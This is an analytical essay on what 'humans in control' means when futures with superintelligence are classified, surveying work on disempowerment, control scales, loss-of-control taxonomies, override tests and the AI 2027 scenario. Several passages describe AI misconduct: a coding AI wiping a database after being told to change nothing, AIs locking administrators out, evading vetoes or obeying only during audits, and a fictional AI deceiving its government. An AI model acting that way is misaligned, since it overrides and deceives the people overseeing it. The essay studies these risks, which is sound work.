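Chin and colleagues report that the philosopher Sven Nyholm treats control as having several dimensions, including whether it is direct or indirect and whether it is robust. A minister who gives the food AI its planting orders has fairly direct control over the harvest, while the voters who choose the minister have indirect control. Indirect control isn't necessarily worse. If voters can replace the minister in a month, they may have more lasting influence over what they eat than the minister does.

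Control is robust if it survives a wide range of circumstances, and fragile otherwise. If parliament can redirect the AI in a normal year but not during a war, or only while one foreign company stays in business, its control is fragile. This distinction helps clarify the word "reliably" in Chin and colleagues' definition. Thirty good harvests in mild weather are poor evidence that people can reliably feed themselves, because they haven't yet had to do it in bad weather.

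An AI's willingness to follow instructions is one of the circumstances that might change. The delivery company can dismiss a driver who ignores his route, but people may have no penalty or reward that matters to a superintelligence. If it follows their instructions only because it wants to, their control is only as robust as that wish. The wish could be very robust, but people would need evidence about the AI's motives to know that. The fact that it had done what they asked so far would be weak evidence.

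Nyholm also denies that control is always good. He argues that self-control usually is good but control over other people usually isn't, with slavery as the extreme case. He thinks some forms of control over AIs might be bad too. Chin and colleagues note Vacek's reply that limited but considerable control over AIs is desirable. Considerable control over a person can also be acceptable, as when parents stop small children from running into the road.

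Nyholm's contrast matters for outcome schemes because "humans in control" sounds like self-control, with humanity running its own affairs. But the entry is also true when some humans use machines to control all the others, which is much closer to slavery.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

Chin and colleagues start from what people can achieve, while the philosopher Adam Bales starts from power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he distinguishes three ways people might lose power to AI systems.

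Domination is illegitimate power over someone. To have power over people is to be able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it partly depends on whether the holder could use it against people's interests. In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, even unused power of this kind is domination, but Bales focuses on power that AIs actually exercise.

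People are incapacitated when they can no longer build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Each can occur without the other two. Suppose an AI wants ore, so it buys some mines and pays the miners extremely well to follow its orders. They have comfortable homes and time for their families, and the AI takes no interest in politics. Nobody has lost their vote or their chance of a good life, but the AI may still dominate the miners. On one view, it doesn't dominate them because they benefit. Bales thinks that benefiting isn't enough and that the AI would have to exercise its power *for* their benefit. A critic could object that, by this standard, most human employers dominate their staff too. Perhaps it matters whether the miners could resign and find other work.

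An AI could incapacitate people without giving them orders. It might take the farmland and water of one province for its own purposes until nobody there could live decently, while a human government still decided the country's course. Bales points out that many AIs with modest needs could also together use up what people in an area need. If this happened on a large scale, though, people would probably lose their influence over civilisation as well.

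Bales imagines a case of disenfranchisement alone, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth govern themselves and live well, but they have no say in almost everything that happens in the galaxy. The AIs might leave Earth alone out of some small concern for people, or because humans have weapons that would make seizing it not worthwhile. Bales leaves open whether this counts as "disempowerment", since he thinks that depends partly on whether it is bad. Many people who worry about losing control would probably accept this outcome. A scheme could accurately list "humans" as in control if its entry was about Earth, and "AI systems" if it was about the galaxy.

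These distinctions separate futures that a control column groups together. Tegmark's benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios both have "AI" in that column. People have lost their influence over civilisation in both, but they can still build pleasant lives only under the benevolent dictator.

### How much power an AI would need

Bales argues that AIs can gain power without humans losing any, because power *to* do things is different from power *over* others, which requires someone to be subject to it. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal. Those resources give an AI power to do things, and one party's gain in that kind of power need not be another's loss. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but the patients can do more as well.

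An AI therefore needs some further reason to disempower people. It might want their labour or fear their interference. But a weak AI couldn't control people, and a sufficiently strong one might have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. These reasons apply only if there is a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where an AI is strong enough to control people and still has something to gain from it. He thinks the zone may not exist. Even inside it, an AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, especially if people had their own AIs to help them retaliate.

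Taking resources is another route, and it doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI may have a use for land whether or not the people on it are useful or dangerous. To ruin human lives on a large scale this way, the AI would probably need what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that covers long periods and vast resources. An example is the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, as opposed to the goal of giving good advice about one share trade in the next minute.

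Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, which he considers speculative to expect. But he accepts that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if AIs are radically more capable than humans, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit, as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom envision.

Outcome schemes assume the first of those conditions, since they sort futures in which someone has built superintelligence. The remaining questions are mostly what the AIs want and whether people can influence it. Superintelligence would also probably be above the Goldilocks zone for labour. If so, an AI that puts people to work is a less natural outcome than one that takes what it needs without giving them orders.

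Fear of interference might last longer, because people could threaten even a very capable AI by building a rival to it. But Bales notes that an AI might deal with this threat by restricting a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People could then keep nearly all of their everyday choices even though they could no longer build a rival.

### Which humans?

Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to humanity as a whole. Humanity avoids it if people decide civilisation's course democratically, but also if that course follows "the dictatorial whims of a single human". A dictator who commands superintelligent machines has therefore not disenfranchised humanity in this sense, even if nobody else has any say. Bales mentions at the outset that a group of humans might use AI to disempower everybody else, but he sets that case aside to study takeover by AIs.

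An outcome scheme meant to cover the main possibilities has to include dictatorship. Most schemes would have to class the dictator under "humans", as they would a tyrant who controls a superintelligence as an "enslaved god". If the dictator shared power with a staff of 200, the outcome would still be classed as "humans in control", although only about one person in forty million would be in control.

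Chin and colleagues would presumably classify this world differently, because they treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. The dictator is in control, while most of his subjects have lost control of a great deal. Humanity has probably lost control too, since at that level they describe it as a collective capacity to set the goals that determine humanity's future. Their example is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and saw it begin to recover. A dictator could have ordered the same ban with the same result, but humanity would not have made the decision collectively.

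Given the same facts about the dictator's world, the two accounts can lead to different conclusions about whether humanity has influence. Bales counts humanity as having influence if at least one human does, while Chin and colleagues require that people be able to act together. Bales's sense suits the question of whether AIs have displaced humans, but most people who ask whether humanity will stay in control probably want to know whether they and their children will have a say.

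Until now the difference has mattered less than it might with superintelligence. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, points out that even dictators currently need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. Those people can refuse or do the job badly, so a ruler has to keep at least some of them content. As long as that is true, "humans in control" implies that a fair number of humans have some influence.

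*AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to use such AI to stage a coup, which could happen even in an established democracy. A ruler whose army and civil service were both made up of obedient AI would no longer depend on anyone's cooperation. Readers who take "humans in control" to mean something like today's governments would then greatly overestimate how many humans it refers to.

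Bales mentions that people might make a plan which AIs carry out after humanity has gone extinct. In a sense humanity would still be directing civilisation, so a scheme based only on whose goals shape events could classify this outcome as "humans in control".

A single "humans in control" entry does show that human wishes still shape events and that AIs haven't simply replaced people as the ones who decide. The dictator's subjects would have reason to care about that, since they might persuade a human ruler or outlive him, although superintelligent doctors could prolong his life. The entry leaves out how many people have influence, which goals they can achieve and how easily they could lose that ability.

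Naming the people and the goal would help more than adding another general category. For the country with the food AI, an entry might state that parliament controls what the farms grow, a foreign company controls whether the AI keeps running, and nobody could feed the cities without the AI. That is too long for most tables, but a citizen could learn from it what she could change and whom she depends on.

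A one-word entry may also fail to show whether a change is for the better. Bales observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control. A scheme with one column would record an AI takeover from a dictator or a democracy as the same change, from "humans" to "AI systems".

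## Is control all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

If a single word can't accurately describe who is in control, we can grade control instead. In the country with the food AI, parliament might get a high mark for choosing the crops and a low one for keeping the AI running. Several authors have built such scales, but they measure different things, such as how an AI responds to an order, how a person and a machine divide a task, or how much harm follows when control fails. Others think the line between losses people can recover from and losses they can't matters more than any scale.

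### Telling a car to stop

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

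Yampolskiy, who first set out the four kinds of control in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that each step from one kind to the next replaces some human command with machine judgement. This is his trade-off between control and safety again. The literal car is at one end and the car that drives to the gym is at the other, while implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. He expects AI systems to gain autonomy as they become more capable, and people to lose control over them. In his view, the best people can get is an equilibrium where they give up some of the AI's capability to keep some control. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version of his argument, calls this equilibrium our best chance of protecting our species.

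The name "delegated control" is misleading. People who delegate a task normally choose to hand it over and can take it back, but the passenger never asked the car to plan her exercise. Yampolskiy writes that "AI is in control" in this case. A reader who saw "delegated control" in a table of futures could easily classify that future under "humans".

He also thinks that delegating control to a well-meaning AI would not keep humans in control. His example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H<sub>0</sub> and the improved version H<sub>10000000</sub>. The AI would carry out the wishes of H<sub>10000000</sub>, even where they conflicted with ours. This is a fair point about who gives the orders, but people often let a better-informed version of themselves decide,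 as when someone asks a friend to hide their cigarettes, and they don't usually feel that a stranger has taken over. Whether people would still be in control depends largely on how much the improved version differs from them.

Some steps may not reduce the passenger's control. If control is the ability to set and achieve goals, a passenger who needs a toilet has more of it in a car that pulls in at a rest stop than in one that obeys her literally and stops dead on the motorway. But if she shouted because she had seen an injured cyclist, driving on to the rest stop would fail her badly. The ranking of the first three kinds of control therefore depends on how well the AI guesses what she wants. A superintelligence would presumably guess very well, which makes aligned control look better than Yampolskiy's trade-off suggests. Delegated control is harder to defend this way, because the passenger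 hasn't set a goal.

The example also leaves out what happens after the car reaches the gym. The passenger still has a good deal of control if the car drives on when she tells it to, but almost none if it locks the doors until she has exercised. Both cases count as delegated control because the car acted without being asked.

Yampolskiy offers a proof that complete control is impossible. Suppose someone orders an explicitly controlled AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. The proof shows that there is at least one order no AI could carry out, but it doesn't rule out more limited control, such as a passenger's ability to stop a car. If being "in control" required that every conceivable order be carried out, nobody would ever have controlled a dog or a bicycle, and every future would be classified the same way. An all-or-nothing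 test therefore needs a standard below perfection, which somebody has to choose.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, the two middle types on Yampolskiy's list. They call aligned control "intention-based control" to avoid confusion with alignment in general, and they exclude explicit and delegated control because each has serious problems of its own. This definition is reasonable for studying whether AI systems might escape their developers, but it would leave a gap in an outcome scheme, because a society whose AI made everyone's choices well, without being asked, might not count as having lost control.

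### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Engineers have been grading the division of work between people and machines since at least the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely and how that changes with the degree of automation. Many later scales are based on their ten-level scale. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a version with nine levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it suggests ways to do the task, at level 3 it ranks them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 the computer chooses and acts by itself. It always informs the human at level 7, informs the human only on request at level 8, and ignores the human at level 9.

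Sheridan was writing for pilots and air traffic controllers, who had argued for years about whether people should stay "in the loop". He replied that the question is which level of automation to use, and that this is "not a binary choice".

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation to recent scales for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name their five levels after the user's role. The roles range from operator, who directs everything the agent does, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch.

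A single level of control can't describe a whole future if control varies between tasks. A country could run its traffic lights at level 9 and its declarations of war at level 1, and an average of the two would describe neither. A single scale is more useful for comparing individual tasks. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will accept from AI, gives each task one of five levels so that even very different tasks can be compared.

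Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale treats more automation as less human control, and proposes a separate axis for each. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it lets the surgeon make finer cuts than she could by hand. Riding a bicycle involves a lot of human control and little automation. An airbag is the reverse, because it has to inflate before anyone could decide to deploy it. A land mine has little of either, since it is a crude device and nobody controls whom it kills once it is laid.

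An accident that Sheridan describes also fits this objection. In 2013 the pilot of Asiana flight 214 disconnected the autopilot on the approach to San Francisco and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the plane's speed. None of the three people monitoring the flight noticed, and the plane hit the sea wall. The pilot had taken over part of the flying, yet the crew had less control than before because they misunderstood what the rest of the automation was doing.

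Shneiderman reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. He also quotes the US Defense Science Board, which in a 2012 report called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. But Shneiderman's own examples are mostly devices whose users know what a good result looks like. A surgeon can see whether a cut is in the right place. People directing a superintelligence might not be able to judge its work, so the surgical robot is only weak evidence that they could combine high automation with high control.

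The ladder also leaves out who can move a system from one level to another. Sheridan distinguishes adaptable automation, whose settings a person has to change, from adaptive automation, which changes its own behaviour according to measurements such as speed or traffic. Two AIs might each run a country's hospitals at level 9. Parliament can move one of them back to level 5 by passing a law, while the other decides for itself when people may take part. People have more control over the first, even though both are at the same level. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. With a superintelligence, it matters a great deal whether people keep making that decision.

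### Grading the harm when control fails

Another approach grades losses of control by their consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) adopted it in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, after finding that existing definitions of loss of control disagree. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a recent case in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* excludes this case, because people could easily regain control by stopping the AI.

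Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set off. They compare interrupting that harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

They use these two measures to define three degrees:

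- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

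Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see which degrees of loss of control researchers have in mind. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an AI could cause the outcome and fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They used existing estimates for the same or a very similar event for half of these, and made rough calculations for the rest. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses, including two engineered pandemics and a war, four ended in extinction, and none was a deviation.

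Their chart plots the 12 scenarios on axes from 0 to 100 for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both, reasoning that worse disasters cost more and that longer ones do too. The conversion formula is:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which scores about 62. This figure is the threshold that the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The line for existential catastrophe is only illustrative, because no numerical definition was found in the literature.

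Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary, and the scores are easy to misread. A mishap costing $1 million would score 41, while the least costly scenario on the chart, at $30 billion, scores 71. The scenario costs 30,000 times as much as the mishap, but its score is less than twice as high. A logarithmic scale is a sensible way to fit such different costs on one chart, as long as readers don't treat the scores as amounts of lost control.

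The chart also gives less information than its two axes suggest. Persistence was hard to estimate separately in dollars, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, which they consider roughly equivalent for these scenarios. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. An AI that ruined a stock exchange in an afternoon and was then permanently switched off would score as high on persistence as on severity.

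Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of deviations that "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold, but this evidence is also weaker than it seems. Writers seldom work out detailed scenarios about minor accidents, so a search for detailed scenarios will mostly find disasters, whatever the term means. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

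The scale's most serious limit for outcome schemes is that it measures harm rather than control. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. They also leave out any loss of control that turns out well, so they could not plot Tegmark's protector god, which takes charge of the world and makes people happy.

Uuk and colleagues describe three degrees: deviation is low in both severity and persistence, bounded loss is high in severity and low in persistence, and strict loss is high in both. They don't name a degree with low severity and high persistence. A protector god would belong there, since it does little obvious harm and nobody can ever remove it.

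Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and recommends different legal duties for the three degrees. The taxonomy suits that purpose quite well, because a regulator needs to treat a deleted database differently from a pandemic and can do so without an exact boundary.

### Losses that people cannot reverse

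The best argument for treating control as all-or-nothing is that some losses are permanent. A country that has lost nearly all control but can regain it may recover after a bad decade, while a country that has lost less control, but permanently, will never be able to correct the mistakes that follow. Most people would probably rather be born in the first country, but a scale of how much control people have at one moment would rank it lower.

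*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough, nor is a temporary delegation or interruption of control.

The paper also allows for degrees of control. It represents people's effective agency at a given time as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It describes the scale as uncalibrated, with no universal threshold, and does not specify how influence is divided among people. The same loss of agency may be temporary in one setting and irreversible in another, so a low number does not show that the loss is permanent.

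Two countries could both score 0.2 because AI ministries make nearly every important decision. In the first, the ministries work under a ten-year contract, thousands of former officials still know how to do the work, and parliament can let the contract lapse. In the second, the last such official died long ago, and the AI holds the only copies of the records and commands the police. Only the second country seems likely to have crossed the line into AI control.

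The line is itself unclear because "realistic" is a matter of degree. If people in the second country had a one in ten thousand chance of regaining influence each century, some readers would call that a realistic chance in the very long run and others wouldn't. The line is also hard to apply, because people living there couldn't observe that the loss was permanent. The paper points out that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and neither does a low estimate of its probability. A writer can state that the loss is permanent in an imagined future, but people in a real one would have to judge whether it was permanent from the obstacles to recovery.

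A scheme that draws a strict line at permanent disempowerment also leaves out long but temporary losses of control. If AIs ruled people for 300 years and then gave up power, that period would not count, even though about ten generations would have lived and died under AI rule.

Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as potentially a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to identify the moment when people lose it. That is a good reason to record degrees of control, even if all that matters in the end is whether people lose it permanently. People who notice that they can reverse fewer decisions each year can act before that happens. If they record only whether control has gone for good, they will learn of the loss when it is too late to act. A careful scheme would therefore include both how much control people have and whether they could get back what they have lost.

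### One scale, two rankings

Recording how much control people have is hard because control consists of several abilities. The example below scores two futures on three of these abilities, using invented numbers from 0 to 1.

In future A, people can choose almost any goal for society and the AI will pursue it. But people understand very little of what it does and can undo less than half of it. In future B, the AI sets most of the goals. It explains its decisions in terms most people can follow, and people can undo nearly all of them.

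| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Understanding decisions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reversing decisions | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Score with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, people have more control in future B. Someone who thinks control is mostly about choosing goals might give that ability a weight of 70% and the other two 15% each. People would then have more control in future A, even though neither future has changed. If the other two abilities split the remaining weight equally, the ranking switches when choosing goals has a weight of about 48%. Two people who gave it slightly different weights, such as 45% and 50%, would therefore disagree about which future left humans more in control.

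Both sets of weights can be reasonable. Someone who expects the AI to be reliable may care mainly about giving it the right goals, while someone who expects it to go wrong will care more about noticing and undoing its errors. They disagree partly about how much to trust the AI, which a single score for control would hide.

Averages can also hide the complete lack of one ability. In a third future, people choose every goal and understand every decision but can reverse nothing, so they score 1, 1 and 0. With equal weights, their average is 0.67, the same as in future B, even though they can't correct any mistakes and people in B can correct nearly all of theirs. Taking the lowest of the three scores avoids this problem, giving 0 for the third future, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for A. But it would also rank a society that scores 0.3 on all three abilities level with B, even though B is better on two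 of them and no worse on the third.

Anyone who places futures on a single axis of human control, as Globaia does, has to choose weights like these and decide whose abilities to score, whether or not they write those choices down.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If a fourth future scored 0.2 for choosing goals, 0.1 for understanding decisions and 0.3 for reversing them, people there would have less control than in A or B, however anyone weighted the three abilities. So control can come in degrees even if not every pair of futures has a correct order. For A and B, publishing the three scores separately would be more informative than arguing about the total.

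## Are people in control if machines make the decisions they sign?

People's ability to choose goals, understand decisions and reverse them is hard to measure in a society where they have always agreed with the AI. Nobody there has tried to reverse a decision, so nobody knows whether they could. The people in charge have nominal authority, a formal right to decide that may or may not let them change what happens. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill is one example. With superintelligence, ministers, judges and company directors could all end up in the same position.

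The override test is whether the outcome would change to match what people wanted if they wanted something different and everything else stayed the same. A change that doesn't match is not enough. For example, a town that gets a tunnel whenever it votes for a bridge, and a bridge whenever it votes for a tunnel, affects the outcome without controlling it.

The answer also depends on whose wishes change. In a referendum that passes by two million votes, no single voter could have changed the result, but the voters together could have.

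### A thousand approvals

Suppose an AI in a city's planning department recommends whether to grant each building permit, and an official has to sign each decision. Last year she approved all 1,000 of the AI's recommendations.

If someone has approved every recommendation an AI made, at least three different histories could have produced that record. She may have read every file and agreed because the recommendations were good. She may have clicked "approve" without reading anything. Or the AI may have learned what she would turn down and avoided recommending it, in which case her wishes shape every decision before she sees it, and she has a great deal of control without ever having refused.

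If an official has refused none of 1,000 recommendations, and the cases were independent and much alike, she probably refuses fewer than 0.3% of such recommendations (the usual 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases). But we can't infer from this rate what would happen if she did refuse one.

*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of when an AI lets people shut it down, includes two conditions that differ in the same way. Let *H* = 0 mean that a person asks the AI to shut down, and *S* = 0 that it does. The weaker condition is

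P(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0

which means that the AI never keeps running after a request to stop. An AI that nobody ever asks to stop meets this condition automatically. The stronger condition is

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

where "do" stands for stepping in and making the request happen, whether or not the person would have made it. An AI meets this one only if it would certainly stop. The official's record is like the weaker condition, and the override test is like the stronger one.

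An auditor could learn more than the record shows by slipping in 20 applications with serious faults and counting how many the official catches. She could also have the official refuse a few sound applications at random, then check whether the buildings go up anyway. Refusing a garden shed would do little harm, but refusing at random to let an AI run a hospital's ventilators could kill someone, so people are least likely to test the overrides that matter most. An AI that recognised the audit could also obey only while it was under way.

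### What a refusal requires

The official was in control only if she could understand what she was refusing, she was able to refuse it, and her refusal had an effect.

She can understand a decision without following the AI's calculations, but she needs to know, for example, that a permit would put forty houses on a flood plain, and she needs time to find that out. She has about two hours for each permit at 1,000 a year, but at 1,000 a day she would have 29 seconds, and her record for the day could look just as good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit what is happening.

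Refusing a permit may be legal but practically impossible. Approving one might take a single click, while refusing takes a forty-page justification. The official might be personally liable for any accident after rejecting the AI's advice, but never after accepting it. Few people in that job would refuse often, whatever they thought of the permits.

An official's refusal can also come too late or have no effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people will struggle to monitor and override agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many agents interact. It adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work, and that it may be impossible to roll back once an agent has done something irreversible.

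*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a slightly different list of what people need when they delegate to AI: comprehension, instruction and control. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, particularly when people can't understand the system or instruct it in the normal way. An official who can't follow the AI's reasons might still be able to unplug it. That would stop the houses on the flood plain, but also every other permit, so it is a poor substitute for being able to choose which permits to approve.

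### The slow executive

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, a paper from the Future of Life Institute, sets a higher standard. He requires five things for "meaningful human control":

- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the AI is doing.
- **Goal modification:** they can change what it aims at.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** there are limits it stays within.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse a particular decision.
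- **Emergency shutdown:** they can turn it off.

He argues that people essentially cannot have this much control over a superintelligence, partly because control sets them against something faster and more strategic than they are. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless.

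Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, illustrates the difficulty with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of her fast-growing company. Several working weeks pass each time she sleeps. With good intentions, the company moves decisions from her to people who can make them in time, because it can't wait for someone who is hardly ever available.

Fifty company days pass during each of her days. If she works for eight hours and spends ten minutes on each decision, she makes 48 decisions in that time, or about one per company day. If the company faces 1,000 important decisions in each of its days, it must make about 999 of them without her. The gap in speed may be even larger. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than humans.

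Aguirre also lists diverging goals among the executive's problems, but the story doesn't depend on them. Even if her staff admire her and want exactly what she wants, she still ends up signing summaries of what they have already done.

This is part of what Aguirre means when he argues that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. A crane gives its operator power and stops when she lets go. He thinks an AI resembles the crane less as it becomes more general and autonomous. The AI does each task better than the people who handed it over, but they make fewer decisions themselves and become worse at judging the ones the AI makes. He concludes that whoever builds superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all.

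*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an AI's incentives. An AI with a settled goal has a reason to make an override less likely, because an override could stop it from reaching the goal. If the goal is human welfare, harming people would make no sense, but the AI can make a veto less likely without harming anyone. In the planning department, it might send its most debatable recommendations late on a Friday with a reassuring summary. In the extreme case, people are well looked after but have a veto they can never actually use.

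The argument applies only to an AI that doesn't think being overridden would help correct its mistakes. An AI that was unsure whether it had understood the official would have a reason to want her refusals, since it could learn about its mistakes from each one.

Aguirre's story is more convincing about individual decisions than about outcomes. Suppose the slow executive decides once a year that the company should leave a line of business, and it leaves within a month. She controls that outcome, however slow she is. She could also keep a short list of matters on which the company must wait for her. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defends something like this list. It argues that an AI that manipulated people into giving it control would still have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints, and that mandatory delays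 for authorisation slow even a superintelligent agent. It adds that important experiments take months or years no matter how fast the agent thinks.

As the paper acknowledges, these safeguards can't stop an agent that bypasses them and acts the moment it gains control. They also slow decisions. If the executive takes an hour to think, her company waits for two days, and a rival that doesn't wait may take its customers. Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition and the economic pressure to delegate would weaken this sort of safeguard. He allows that a controlled superintelligence may be technically possible, through formally verified systems whose capabilities expand gradually, but he thinks it would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

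### Directing experts one cannot follow

If control required people to follow every step of a decision, hardly anyone would control anything now. A patient can't follow her surgeon's reasoning in detail, and a transport minister can't check the calculations for a bridge. Yet we don't usually say the surgeon rules the patient, because the patient can stop the operation by refusing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems owe people fiduciary duties like those of a professional adviser. The systems would be loyal, be open about what they do, and get informed consent for important decisions. They would also help their operators forecast the long-term effects of a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that automation reduces direct control over specific decisions, but they think these duties would keep people's authority real rather than nominal.

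This is a strong reply to the demand for comprehensibility. Whether it also helps with the rest of Aguirre's conditions depends on why the patient's authority works. She can ask a second surgeon who knows as much as the first, and she can feel whether her knee still hurts. If the surgeon lies to her, other surgeons can explain the lie to a court, and the court can punish the surgeon. The surgeon's advantage over her is large, but it is limited to one subject and shared by many other people.

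*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligence's advantage would differ in kind from that of earlier authorities. Their advantage was bounded, and they belonged to a society that could enforce rules on them, while a superintelligence might be beyond enforcement. Even so, the paper observes, the emergency powers of Roman dictators and modern governments tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that kept them stable weakened. A superintelligence's powers might expand without any emergency, because it would visibly outperform human institutions on one problem after another and gradually displace them.

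Some of the patient's protections would probably survive. People could still tell whether trains arrived and whether they themselves were in pain. A second superintelligence could check the first, if the two didn't share a developer and blind spots. Other protections look weaker. A judge can't enforce a duty of loyalty without recognising a breach, and no human expert could testify that a superintelligence's advice was subtly disloyal. The forecasts meant to help people judge its plans would also come from AI.

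So the comparison with experts holds best for decisions whose results people can see fairly soon and undo if they dislike them. It holds much less well for a plan whose drawbacks would appear in sixty years. The patient would be in a similar position if every other surgeon had trained under the one she was suing, because she would have no independent expert to judge that surgeon's work.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

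Most scenarios mention nominal rulers only in passing, but *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, follows one for several years. It has two endings. The "slowdown" ending is meant to show how humans would most plausibly remain in control, but not to recommend a plan.

A fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then cut off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate, question isolated copies until their stories contradict each other, and shut Agent-4 down. The committee passes the override test because human researchers had explained the evidence to its members, the members were free to vote either way, and the AI could not undo the result.

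The committee's formal powers then grow. It comes to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI.

Meanwhile they understand less and less. Their superintelligence, Safer-4, includes almost half a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed, close to the ratio in Aguirre's story. AIs produce most of the tests and arguments that show it to be trustworthy. At a summit with China, some American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, but the AIs on both sides actually steer the talks.

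The two AIs then negotiate a treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is secretly working for itself and tells its government a cover story. Both governments sign the treaty. Their signatures look the same, and each government has what seems like excellent evidence that its AI is loyal.

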